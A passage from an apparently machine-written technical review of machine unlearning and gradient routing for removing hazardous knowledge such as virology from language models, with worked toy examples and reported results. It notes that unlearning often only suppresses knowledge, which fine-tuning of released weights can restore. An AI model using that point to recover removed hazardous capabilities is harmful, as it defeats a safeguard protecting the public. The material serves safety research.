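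Earlier work cited by Csordás and colleagues showed that a mask can also make a useful subnetwork out of random weights, so Lepori and colleagues ran the whole procedure on untrained networks as a control. Three of the six results for ResNet-50, an image network, were no different from the control. The other three and all the language results differed, so training had evidently produced some separation in those cases.

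Removing a random set of weights should hurt both rules about equally, so the difference in accuracy between the two rules controls for general damage. But it doesn't show how large that damage was. Scores of 50% and 70% give the same difference as scores of 80% and 100%. The results therefore show that deleting one rule reduced accuracy on it more than on the other, but not that accuracy on the other was unchanged.

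Starting from pretrained weights made the separation more consistent for BERT but not for the image networks. This is mildly encouraging for language models, but the BERT model had only four layers, and the rules in each pair were far simpler than a school subject.

### Shared weights with separate directions

Examining individual weights can also make two tasks look more entangled than they are. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights (3, 1). Its input is always (1, 1) in one task and (1, −1) in the other, so its outputs are 4 and 2. Zeroing either weight changes both outputs, so ablation would classify both weights as shared. But the tasks use orthogonal directions in the space of weights, so the first can be removed without affecting the second. Subtracting (2, 2) from the weights leaves (1, −1), which outputs 0 for the first task and still outputs 2 for the second.

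In *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2024) look for such directions in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. For each task, they replace the model's weights with random ones and train it on that task alone, one layer at a time. They modify only the attention weights and limit each matrix to rank 16, so it can act along at most 16 directions. The resulting matrices T estimate what the task contributes to the model. Subtracting T from the original weights W deletes the task.

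If another task uses similar directions, this also damages the other task. Lizzo and Heck therefore take the singular vectors of both matrices, which are the orthogonal directions along which each matrix acts. From every direction uₖ of the task they want to delete, they subtract whatever lies along the directions vⱼ of the task they want to keep:

$$u_k' = u_k - \sum_j \frac{u_k\cdot v_j}{v_j\cdot v_j}\,v_j$$

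They then rebuild the matrix from the adjusted directions and subtract it from W. They call the adjustment subspace discrimination. In the earlier example with two vectors, this adjustment corresponds to projecting out a − 0.64b.

Lizzo and Heck tested the method on two pairs of related tasks. The first pair was arithmetic and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The second was NarrativeQA, which asks about books and film scripts, and NaturalQuestions, which uses questions from Google searches. The table gives the percentage of the original score that remained.

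| Task deleted | Neighbour | Deleted task, plain subtraction | Deleted task, with discrimination | Neighbour, plain subtraction | Neighbour, with discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Arithmetic | 4 | 18 | 64 | 96 |
| Arithmetic | GSM8K | 3 | 83 | 18 | 95 |
| NarrativeQA | NaturalQuestions | 15 | 17 | 39 | 92 |
| NaturalQuestions | NarrativeQA | 21 | 22 | 54 | 90 |

In three of the four cases, discrimination protected most of the neighbour and the deletion still worked. The deletion failed for arithmetic, which kept 83% of its score. Lizzo and Heck suggest that the directions for arithmetic lie entirely within those for GSM8K, since word problems need arithmetic. If so, subtracting the shared directions leaves little to delete. A developer would face the same problem if the hazardous part of virology consisted of general biology applied to a particular virus.

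It is unclear why the method works, because two networks with the same abilities can encode them along different directions, and nothing in the procedure forces a network trained from random weights to match the pretrained one. The main evidence that the directions correspond is that subtracting them has such selective effects. Lizzo and Heck measured these effects only by task scores, so the deleted abilities might return quickly with fine-tuning.

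Deleting the shared directions themselves, however, can erase what a model has learned. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) studied models that had learned facts about invented people and could answer questions about them in several languages. The weight directions for different languages overlapped considerably. Removing the shared directions made the models forget the facts in all the languages, while removing the directions specific to one language mainly affected that language. The shared region was necessary here, as one might expect when the two "concepts" are the same facts in different languages.

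### Edits that do not interfere

UNLEARN adjusts one edit to protect one neighbouring task. A more general question is when edits for different tasks can be added together without affecting one another. *Task arithmetic* makes such edits by fine-tuning a model on a task and recording the change in its parameters as a task vector, τ. Adding τ to the model's parameters improves its performance on the task, and subtracting τ is meant to remove that ability.

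*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) argues that this works only if the model has a property called weight disentanglement. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) defines it for a model f with pretrained parameters θ₀, tasks 1 to T, and a set of inputs Dᵢ for each task. For any strengths αₜ, positive or negative,

$$f\Big(x;\ \theta_0+\sum_t \alpha_t\tau_t\Big)=\begin{cases} f(x;\ \theta_0+\alpha_i\tau_i) & \text{if } x\in D_i\\ f(x;\ \theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to no task.}\end{cases}$$

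Only a task's own vector may change the model's output on that task's inputs. This condition applies to the edited model's behavior, so two task vectors may change the same weights, as in the neuron with two inputs.

For related concepts, the definition has an awkward consequence. Suppose that a text x belongs to both virology and general biology. The model's output on x must then depend only on the virology edit and also only on the biology edit. Setting the biology edit to zero gives

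$$f(x;\ \theta_0+\alpha_1\tau_1) = f(x;\ \theta_0),$$

so the virology edit can't change the output on x at all. The condition therefore works only if each text belongs to one concept. Someone who wants to delete virology from texts that also contain biology would have to say which behaviour on those texts should change.

Real models meet the condition only approximately. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* reports that interference between tasks in CLIP was very low near the pretrained parameters. This may explain why task vectors work better after short fine-tuning with small steps, and when scaled by a factor below 1.

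One way to reduce interference is to replace the network with a linear approximation around its pretrained parameters, so that outputs change in proportion to the edit. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that these linearised models keep more of their relative performance after edits. Their absolute performance is still worse, because ordinary networks learn each task much better. *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024) claims that fine-tuning only the attention modules keeps interference low over a wider range of edit strengths.

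### Suppressing part of a neuron's range

The methods so far treat a weight or direction as a unit, but a neuron may respond to two concepts at different levels. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in two language models, including Google's Gemma 2 2B. They listed the 80 neurons with the highest average activation for each concept. For nouns, verbs and two other parts of speech, about 38% of the listed neurons in Gemma appeared in all four lists.

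Such a neuron may still distinguish the concepts if its activations fall in different ranges. To measure this, Fereidouni and colleagues compare the distributions of its activations, f₁ to fₖ, for k concepts:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H\big(\tfrac1k\sum_i f_i\big)-\tfrac1k\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Gemma's neurons had an average D between 0.31 and 0.41 on five sets of concepts, so most neurons separated the concepts only partly. Sparse autoencoders scored between 0.43 and 0.71. Part of this gain may come from the scoring rule, which gives a neuron a score of 1 whenever it is active for only one concept.

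Their intervention suppresses an activation x according to how likely it is to have come from the target concept i:

$$\tilde{x} = (1-\pi_i(x))\,x, \qquad \pi_i(x)=\frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_m f_m(x)}$$

The method leaves an activation unchanged if it is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target concept's mean. Suppose the target is virology, and a neuron's activation averages 10 on virology and 6 on other biology, where both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The method reduces an activation of 10 to almost zero, halves an activation of 8, and leaves an activation of 6 unchanged. If the two distributions were identical, it would halve the typical activations for both concepts.

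Fereidouni and colleagues scored each method by how much more accuracy dropped for the target concept than for the others. Their method was more selective with sparse autoencoders than with the model's own neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they zeroed whole neurons instead, the autoencoders were more selective in only 19 of 40. Their method also raised the model's loss on ordinary text less than the other methods they tested.

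A neuron that serves two concepts can therefore sometimes be edited for one and still work for the other. But these concepts were categories such as parts of speech, emotions and news topics, and the tests measured whether the model could still classify them. As with LEACE, the knowledge may remain, and anyone who controls the model can run it without the edit.

### Testing locations against a known answer

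All these methods infer where a network stores something from how it behaves. Several results give reason to doubt such inferences. According to *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), Hase and colleagues (2023) found that targeting the parameters a localization method selects does not explain whether an edit to a fact succeeds, and Lee and colleagues (2025) found the same for unlearning.

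One possible reason is that many methods locate the wrong parts of the model. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the parts that look up a fact from the later parts that extract it for an answer. Methods that trace effects on the output may pick out the later parts. If an edit changes only those, the fact remains in the activations, and an attacker may find another way to extract it. The paper therefore proposes editing the lookup stage. To locate it, the researchers check at which layers a simple classifier can read off the fact, such as which sport an athlete plays.

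Two localization methods can agree and still both be wrong, so Boglioni and colleagues chose where to store the information before the models learned it. They continued training two open language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. Text about a person could update only that group's weights, while ordinary text could update all of them. Three groups supplied the details to forget, and the other three the details to keep.

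The researchers then try to remove the first set of details using an unlearning method that isn't given their location. To score its precision, they rank the weights by how much, and in which direction, the method changed them. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the correct set ranks above one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They calculate the score in several ways and report each method's best result.

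Boglioni and colleagues tested three methods. SimNPO trains the model to give the unwanted answers lower probability and can change any weight. AlphaEdit modifies layers that earlier work identified as storing facts. MemFlex uses gradients to choose parts of the model where the data to forget and the data to keep require different changes. When the 1-billion-parameter model had to forget email addresses, SimNPO had the highest precision of the three, at only 0.515, yet it suppressed the addresses almost as well as OracleGrad, a simple method for which the researchers specified the weights to change. Suppressing the output is therefore almost no evidence that a method found the right weights.

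To test whether the addresses were still in the model, the researchers fine-tuned it on other people's details and asked for each forgotten address up to 200 times. The model produced many of the addresses after removal with AlphaEdit or MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after OracleGrad. This suggests that removal lasts better when it changes the right weights, but OracleGrad also used a different training objective, which may explain part of its advantage. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, even though it did not use the location of the weights.

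Older mask studies could show that a set of weights was sufficient for a task or that removing it did harm, but they had no record of where training had put the ability. LACUNA provides that record, and the methods it found to be imprecise are recent. Boglioni and colleagues did not test learned masks or UNLEARN, which might do better. The test may also be harder than a natural case, because the correct weights are scattered at random and a search for whole layers or modules could never isolate them. But Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may not store memories in any small set of weights.

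LACUNA also keeps the two sets of details in separate weights, so it can't test whether a method can identify weights that two concepts share. The same technique could test this if training on both groups updated a third set of weights. Researchers would then know which weights were shared and could delete them to see whether either group's details survived.

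## Unlearning one body of knowledge and keeping its neighbour in language models

An unlearning method can suppress an answer without finding the weights that store it, as the test with invented people showed. Most methods for language models don't try to locate those weights. They fine-tune a trained model until it does badly on the forget set, usually while also training it on a retain set to limit the damage to everything else.

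### The main update rules

Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step on the forget set, so the model gives those texts a lower probability. Many versions combine this with ordinary descent on the retain set:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big(\nabla \ell_{\text{forget}} - \lambda\,\nabla \ell_{\text{retain}}\big)$$

Here θ denotes the parameters, η is the step size, and λ is the weight on the retain loss. Other versions replace the retain loss with a penalty on changes in the model's predictions for retain texts.

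Gradient ascent has no natural end, because the forget loss can rise without limit. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, call an adaptive form of gradient ascent, slows down as the model forgets. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to a forget answer, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. Differentiating the NPO loss shows that it multiplies each ascent step by

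$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}},$$

where β is a setting. With β = 1, this factor is 1 at the start and about 0.18 once the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), changes activations instead of predictions. It pushes the activations for forget texts towards a random vector, and keeps those for retain texts close to their values in the original model. With squared distances, the loss is

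$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\lVert h_\theta(x)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2,$$

where h is the activation vector in a chosen layer, u is a random direction and c is a length. Later layers then receive a meaningless vector for a virology text. But suppose that this layer gives a virology text and a biology text the same activations and can't learn to distinguish them. The two terms then pull one vector towards different targets, and with α = 1 both texts finish halfway between the original vector and the random one.

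### Opposed gradients on a shared weight

A model with three weights, w, shows how gradient ascent causes collateral damage. Its inputs are the two vectors from the earlier example, a = (0.8, 0.6, 0) for a virology text and b = (0.8, 0, 0.6) for a biology text, and its predictions are w·a and w·b. Both predictions use the first weight, but only the virology prediction uses the second and only the biology prediction uses the third.

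With a squared loss, ascent on the virology text moves the weights along a. Moving them by a changes the virology prediction by 1 and the biology prediction by 0.64, because the shared weight rises by 0.8. If the biology prediction was correct before, its squared error is now 0.41.

Descent on the biology text pushes the shared weight back down. Moving the weights by −0.64b restores the biology prediction but shrinks the change in the virology prediction from 1 to 0.59, undoing 41% of the unlearning. Further rounds of ascent and descent can still make the virology prediction arbitrarily wrong while restoring the biology prediction each time.

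However, the repair works only for the biology text in the retain set. The shared weight ends 0.29 above its starting value, so the prediction for a text that depends on genetics alone, with the input (1, 0, 0), is still off by 0.29.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, prove a more general result for linear regression. They delete one data point, x_f, by gradient ascent and compare the result with a model retrained without it. In a large dataset, the extra expected loss on a retained point x_q is approximately

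$$c\,\sigma^2\,(x_q\cdot x_f)^2,$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the data and c depends on the deleted point and the ascent steps but not on x_q. The damage grows with the square of the overlap, as it did when Fraser and Wielopolski suppressed red in their colour autoencoder. Each ascent step also multiplies the error on the deleted point by the same factor, so the damage accelerates if nobody stops the process.

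They also analyse a method that trains the model on random labels for the forget set. Fine-tuning on the whole retain set can make the model's predictions on the retained training points match those of a retrained model again, but its predictions may still differ on new points that overlap with the forget set, as with the genetics text above.

### What should survive

The example with three weights doesn't settle whether unlearning should preserve genetics. In *DUSK*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) define the goal of unlearning as a model indistinguishable from one retrained on the retain set alone, so it must keep any fact that also appears in the retain set. The standard for deleting one concept and keeping its neighbour is then a model trained on filtered data.

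*DUSK*, a 2025 preprint, tests this with 120 invented professors, each with 20 questions and answers. Five documents describe them in different styles, such as an interview and a list. All five documents cover the same 60 professors, and each also covers 12 who appear in no other document. One document is the forget set. The model should forget the 12 professors who appear only in that document, but keep the 60 shared professors and the 48 who appear only in the other documents.

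They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on all five documents to produce the model for unlearning, and on only the four retained documents to produce the retrained reference. They then measured seven things.

| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Verbatim memorization | Whether the model can continue passages from the forget document in their original wording |
| Unique forget knowledge | Questions about the 12 professors in the forget document only |
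| Shared knowledge | Questions about the 60 shared professors |
| Unique retain knowledge | Questions that only the retained documents can answer |
| Downstream capability | Average score on six standard benchmarks |
| Privacy leakage | Whether the forget document looks as familiar to the model as it does to the retrained one |
| Retain deviation | The same comparison for the retained documents |

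The next table gives scores on four of these for some of the nine methods. The first three score columns show how closely the model's answers match the correct wording, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Unique forget | Shared | Unique retain | Downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
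| Gradient ascent with retain descent | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| Task vector subtraction | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |

No method came close to matching the retrained model. Gradient ascent removed the most unique knowledge but also lost about half of the shared knowledge. RMU preserved the most shared knowledge, but the model could still answer many of the questions it should no longer have been able to answer. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage.

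Most methods damaged shared knowledge more than knowledge unique to the retained documents. One likely reason is that 60 of the 72 professors in the forget document also appear in retained documents, so gradient ascent on the forget document mostly raises the loss on facts that the model should keep. A virology paper would present the same problem, because much of its text is ordinary biology.

The privacy measure shows a related effect. The forget document is partly familiar even to the retrained model, because the shared professors appear elsewhere in its training data. Most methods made the document less familiar than it is to the retrained model. NPO left it more familiar, but still changed how the model responded to the retained documents.

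The stopping rule makes it hard to rank the methods. Jeung and colleagues stopped each one after the first pass through the data that brought the unique retain score below 70, so some damage was certain. The methods also fell below 70 by different amounts. For example, NPO ended at 69.6 and gradient ascent at 52.5. Adding retain descent seems to make gradient ascent less damaging, but the combined method may have the same trade-off between forgetting and retention and may only have unlearned less by the time it was stopped.

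Retraining may also be the wrong ideal for hazardous knowledge, since even a retrained model might infer something dangerous from general biology. A developer might then want the unlearned model to retain less knowledge than the retrained one, even if that means losing some general biology.

### Where the damage falls

Studies of which neighbours are most vulnerable disagree partly because they define a neighbour differently. Chang and Lee compared three definitions by making Llama 3 8B forget questions about ten famous people. If J. K. Rowling were one of them, a question about Mark Twain would be a neighbour by profession, and one about Emma Watson would be a neighbour by association. "When was Nelson Mandela born?" would be a neighbour by wording, because the questions to be forgotten would include "When was J. K. Rowling born?"

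They measured similarity in wording by replacing names, dates and titles with placeholders and counting the edits needed to turn one question into another. For the other two groups, they chose questions worded differently from the forget questions. The table gives the percentage of its original score that the model lost on each group. One method trained the model to answer "I don't know", and another, direct preference optimization (DPO), trained it to prefer such refusals to the original answers.

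| Method | Association | Profession | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 | 43 | 51 |
| NPO | 43 | 43 | 52 |
| "I don't know" training | 72 | 74 | 77 |
| DPO | 76 | 70 | 82 |

Neighbours with similar wording suffered the most damage with every method. Chang and Lee claim the same result for TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, but their scores don't support it. Gradient ascent lowered scores by 42% for neighbours by profession and 35% for neighbours by wording. The other two groups of results that involve refusals also show larger losses for neighbours by profession, and NPO lowered scores for both kinds of neighbour by 61%.

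They also paraphrased the questions to check whether the damage depended on the exact wording. The questions that had originally resembled the forget set still lost a larger share of their score than the others did. But they had started from a higher score, and after gradient ascent the two groups scored almost the same (0.310 and 0.313). The paraphrases are therefore weaker evidence for a lasting effect of wording than they would seem from the percentage losses alone.

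The choice of retain set also matters, and no single set was best for everything, even with one method. With gradient ascent and retain descent, the score on similarly worded questions was 0.535 when the retain set contained other questions of that kind, and 0.239 when it contained neighbours by profession. But retaining neighbours by association protected both other groups better than retaining similarly worded questions did.

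Dolgova and Stich define neighbours by the similarity of their activations. They count as collateral forgetting only the damage that retraining without the removed data would not have caused, because removing data can itself make a model worse at related subjects, as the medical filtering experiment showed.

One experiment used gradient ascent to make an image classifier forget half of its training images of couches. Afterwards, its accuracy on all the retained training images was 98.6%, close to the 99.9% of a model retrained without the deleted images. On the retained couches, however, its accuracy was only 66.6%, compared with 99.7% after retraining. It also forgot too little about the deleted couches, still recognising 68.6% of them, compared with 47.4% for the retrained model.

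Dolgova and Stich reduced both errors by using better targets for the forget set. They trained a small classifier on retained images that resembled the deleted couches and used its predictions as the targets. Accuracy was then 53.4% on the deleted couches and 97.4% on the retained ones. When they trained the small classifier on randomly chosen retained images instead, it recognised almost none of the deleted couches, and the unlearned model moved much further from the retrained one. The method therefore depends on having retained images that closely resemble the deleted ones. They tested it only on image classifiers.

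A third possibility is that facts become neighbours because a model learned them from the same passage. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught language models identical facts about invented people but varied how the training text presented them, for example by giving a man's birthplace, job, wife and children in a single paragraph. They then unlearned some of the facts using gradient ascent or task vectors, and measured the trade-off between forgetting those facts and keeping the rest.

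Removing one fact that a language model had learned from a paragraph was harder than removing everything it had learned from that paragraph. Removing a single fact became easier when the paragraph had stated each fact in a separate sentence. The facts were the same in both versions, so their meaning alone cannot explain why one version was easier.

Facts were also harder to remove if the model had learned them from several paraphrases, but easier to remove if it had learned the facts to be kept from several paraphrases. Paraphrasing both sets of facts improved the overall trade-off. All these results come from fine-tuned models, and virology learned over a long pretraining run may behave differently.

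In *Designing Controllable Benchmarks for LLM Unlearning*, Xiong, Pepe and Chang define neighbours by shared names and other entities. They unlearned a set of BBC News articles and then asked questions about other articles, which shared either many or few entities with that set. Performance fell more on the questions with less overlap, the opposite of what one would expect if shared entities caused the damage.

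They also tried reducing the forget articles to bare facts, each with two entities and the relation between them. With gradient ascent and the original retain set, this reduced the loss on retained questions from 24.9% to 16.5%, while forgetting fell only from 47.9% to 43.6%. On the Harry Potter books, it protected retained knowledge even more but also made the model forget much less. Keeping only the target facts can therefore help, but it may leave too little text to remove material the model has memorised closely.

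These definitions suit different purposes. Wording is easy to control in a set of questions, while activations can also be compared for images, which have no wording. Passages matter to someone who can still rearrange the training data, and entities work well for news. The definitions could also overlap inside a network. Two questions about dates of birth may produce similar activations just before the answer, even if the people have nothing in common. Facts from one paragraph may have similar activations because the model learned to predict them in the same context.

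If so, the results on wording, activations and passages would all reflect the same mechanism as the dot product in the linear model. Chang and Lee found that gradients for similarly worded questions grew faster during unlearning. This doesn't show whether the mechanism is the same, because they measured the size of the gradients, and the spread of damage also depends on whether the gradients point in the same direction.

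The result on shared entities conflicts with the simple rule that more overlap means more damage, and Chang and Lee's results on TOFU conflict with their own claim about wording. When unlearning virology, it would be sensible to test biology in several formats. Unlearning from virology quiz questions might harm quiz answers about plants more than it harms an essay about genetics, and a single test could miss this.

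### Forgetting first and repairing neighbours afterwards

In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) propose splitting the retain set into an adjacent part, which is closely related to the forget set, and a remote part, which contains everything else, so that close neighbours can be treated separately. They aim for the lowest possible accuracy on the forget set rather than trying to match a retrained model.

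The first phase raises the forget loss while holding the remote loss at its original value. Let g be the difference between the current remote loss and its original value. The method minimises an augmented Lagrangian, a standard way to optimise one quantity while keeping another fixed:

$$-\ell_{\text{forget}}+\lambda g+\frac{\mu}{2}g^2$$

After each step, λ changes by μg. Cheng and colleagues set μ to 10, so if the remote loss is 0.02 too high, λ rises by 0.2 and the next step gives more weight to protecting the remote set. If the remote loss is too low, λ falls. The developer therefore doesn't have to find a good fixed weight by trial and error.

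The first phase leaves out the adjacent set, because its gradients conflict with those of the forget set. Performance on close neighbours therefore usually drops, and the second phase tries to restore it. At each step, the method computes the gradient that would improve the adjacent set and removes any part that would affect the forget or remote loss:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\big(\nabla\ell_{\text{adj}}-\mathrm{Proj}_V\nabla\ell_{\text{adj}}\big),\qquad V=\mathrm{span}\{\nabla\tilde\ell_{\text{forget}},\nabla\ell_{\text{remote}}\}$$

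A small enough step barely changes the forget and remote losses. It lowers the adjacent loss unless that loss's gradient lies entirely in V, which leaves no direction to step in.

In the three-weight model, ordinary descent on the biology text undid 41% of the virology unlearning. The projected update instead moves along b − 0.64a, which is orthogonal to a, so it can completely repair the biology prediction while leaving the virology prediction as wrong as before.

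The tilde in the formula marks a change to the forget loss, which is needed because the model can relearn some forget examples even if the average loss stays constant. Suppose two forget examples each have a loss of 5 after the first phase. Repairing their neighbours might change these losses to 0.1 and 9.9. The average would still be 5, but the model would get the first example right again. Cheng and colleagues observed this pattern when they used the average alone.

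They therefore add a measure of how far the whole distribution of losses has moved, the Wasserstein-2 distance. To calculate it, they sort the losses from the end of the first phase, sort the current losses, and compare them in order:

$$W_2=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\bar a_i-\bar b_i)^2},\qquad \tilde\ell_{\text{forget}}=(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{forget}}+\alpha W_2^2$$

In the example, W₂ is 4.9 even though the average hasn't changed. With α = 0.5, the value used in the main experiments, the projection holds the sum of the two terms steady, so the average loss can still fall a little as the distribution shifts.

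Cheng and colleagues prove a limit on how much accuracy can return. If the second phase leaves the modified loss exactly unchanged and α = 0.5, accuracy on the forget set is at most

$$\frac{1}{(m-\log n)^2},$$

where n is the number of classes and m is the smallest loss on any forget example after the first phase. With 20 classes and m = 10, the limit is about 2%.

### Gains and limits of the repair

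Cheng and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that sorts photographs into 20 broad categories, such as fish. The forget set was aquarium fish, and the adjacent set was four other kinds of fish. The table gives accuracy on new images.

| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 90.0 | 80.0 | 85.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 62.3 | 77.8 | 83.9 |
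| Gradient ascent | 56.0 | 59.0 | 80.6 |
| SalUn | 3.0 | 34.9 | 71.8 |
| DELETE | 0.7 | 2.8 | 82.1 |
| Two-phase method | 2.3 | 78.2 | 81.1 |

DELETE, a method designed to forget whole classes, nearly stopped the classifier from recognising any fish. The two-phase method removed aquarium fish almost as thoroughly but lowered accuracy on the other fish by less than two points. Removing its Wasserstein term raised accuracy on the training images of aquarium fish from zero to 18.9%. It also raised accuracy on new images of the other fish, to 87.0%, so the term strengthened forgetting but somewhat reduced accuracy on the other fish.

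The gains were smaller when the forget and adjacent sets were harder to distinguish. On photographs of faces, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 25.5% on new forget images and from 89.9% to 75.1% on the adjacent set. Accuracy on the forget images used in training fell to 1.9%, so the forgetting generalised only partly to new images.

The method also relied on knowing which neighbours to protect, which a developer might not know. Its second phase trained directly on images of the four kinds of fish in the adjacent set, so accuracy on new images of those fish doesn't measure the effect on a neighbour that nobody thought to include. For biology, someone would have to anticipate which subjects virology unlearning might damage and collect text about each.

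Driving accuracy on aquarium fish to zero also does more than remove what the model learned from them. A classifier retrained without those images would presumably still label some aquarium fish as fish, because they resemble the other kinds. The unlearned classifier has learned to reject the correct category. This may be acceptable when the correct answer is dangerous, but it fails the standard that Jeung and colleagues set.

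Cheng and colleagues' only language experiment used RoBERTa, which they trained to classify sentences as toxic or normal. They started with a version that had learned to label toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal, and tried to undo this without changing how it classified harmless sentences about the same group. The share of new toxic sentences it mislabelled fell from 78.1% to 14.3%, but its accuracy on harmless ones also fell, from 95.5% to 85.9%.

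Correcting a label is much simpler than removing virology from a model that writes text. The guarantee would be nearly useless for such a model if each possible next token counted as a class. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, log n is about 11.5, so the limit would be below 100% only if every forget token had a loss above 12.5, which is worse than guessing tokens at random.

### Whether the knowledge is gone

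The *DUSK* preprint found that most methods sharply reduced word-for-word copying of the forget document, but the models could still answer many questions about facts that appeared only in that document. Someone testing only for copied text would have concluded that the removal had worked.

Relearning results from 2025 and 2026 mostly suggest that unlearning suppresses knowledge instead of removing it, as with biology knowledge after RMU and many of the email addresses in the LACUNA experiments. Some methods resisted relearning better for particular kinds of information, so these results do not show that every form of unlearning only suppresses knowledge.

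The model with three weights suggests why a little fine-tuning can restore so much unlearned knowledge. Unlearning changed the virology predictions by moving the weights along a. Fine-tuning on one virology text moves them back, which also improves the predictions for other virology texts with similar inputs. A large language model is far more complicated, but the same kind of transfer that spreads damage to neighbouring knowledge could also spread the recovery.

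How much this matters depends on who can change the parameters. A developer who offers a model only through a website can refuse to let users fine-tune it, so suppressing the model's knowledge of virology may provide some protection. Once the developer has released the parameters, anyone with suitable text can try to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning.

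## Giving one concept its own parameters during training

Gradient routing tries to separate two concepts during training, whereas unlearning starts after the network has mixed them in the same weights. The developer chooses a region of the network before training, lets text about one concept, such as virology, update only that region, and deletes the region at the end. If this works, nobody has to search the finished network for virology, because the developer decided where it would be stored.

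### Masking the backward pass

Training processes each text in two passes. In the forward pass, the network makes its predictions. In the backward pass, the training program works back from the loss to find how each parameter should change. Cloud and colleagues leave the forward pass as it is and multiply the gradients in the backward pass by chosen factors. If v is an intermediate number in the network, and u stands for each number that the network computes directly from v, the gradient becomes

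$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

The developer can set the factors α separately for each piece of data. A factor of 1 gives ordinary training, and a factor of 0 blocks the gradient. A negative factor reverses the gradient, so the parameters that receive it get worse at predicting that piece of data.

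This takes one line of code, which replaces an activation h with mh + (1 − m)h̄, where m is the mask and h̄ is a copy of h that the backward pass treats as a constant. The value is still h, but the backward pass multiplies its gradient by m.

The three-weight model used for gradient ascent also shows what routing can achieve. Its input is (0.8, 0.6, 0) for a virology text and (0.8, 0, 0.6) for a biology text. Suppose that the correct prediction is 1 for both and that all weights start at zero. Ordinary training on both texts produces weights of about (0.98, 0.37, 0.37). Deleting the second weight, which only virology uses, lowers the virology prediction only from 1 to 0.78, because training put most of virology into the shared weight.

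If the virology text can update only the second weight, training ends at (0.8, 0.6, 0.6). Deleting the second weight lowers the virology prediction to 0.64 and leaves the biology prediction at 1. A model trained on the biology text alone would also predict 0.64 for virology, so in this example routing and deletion give the same result as data filtering. The shared weight stays, so the model keeps whatever it learned about virology from the biology text.

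### Splitting the code for handwritten digits

In their first experiment, Cloud and colleagues tried to separate two groups of handwritten digits inside an autoencoder with a 32-number code. Gradients from images of 0–4 could pass only through the top 16 numbers, and gradients from images of 5–9 only through the bottom 16. To test the split, the researchers trained an extra decoder that received only the bottom half and could not influence the code. If the split had worked, this decoder could rebuild 5–9 but not 0–4.

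Routing alone did not produce this split, because training on either group also gives an encoder a usable code for the other. The researchers added an L1 penalty, which penalizes the absolute size of the numbers in the code. This discourages the encoder from recording anything that doesn't reduce the error enough to outweigh the penalty. They also penalized correlations between the two halves of the code, but the split appeared without this second penalty too.

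The table gives the extra decoder's average error per pixel.

| Training | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing with penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing without penalties, one main decoder | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing without penalties, a main decoder for each group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Penalties without routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Only 5–9 in the data, no penalty | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Only 5–9 in the data, L1 penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |

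With routing and penalties, the extra decoder produced almost the same blur for every image of 0–4. Without penalties, the bottom half worked equally well or equally badly for both groups. Much of the split came from the penalty, since filtering the data and adding a penalty gave a similar result (last row). But routing also partly worked when all ten digits could update the bottom half and only 5–9 were kept out of the top half, with errors of 0.23 and 0.13 under a stronger penalty.

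Cloud and colleagues call this separation "unnatural" for the network. The results were less striking with other settings. When they repeated the experiment with a 100-class image classifier, routing separated two groups of 50 classes but considerably reduced accuracy. Their language model experiments used much weaker penalties, and in the main one the penalty had no measurable effect on the loss.

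### Expand, Route, Ablate

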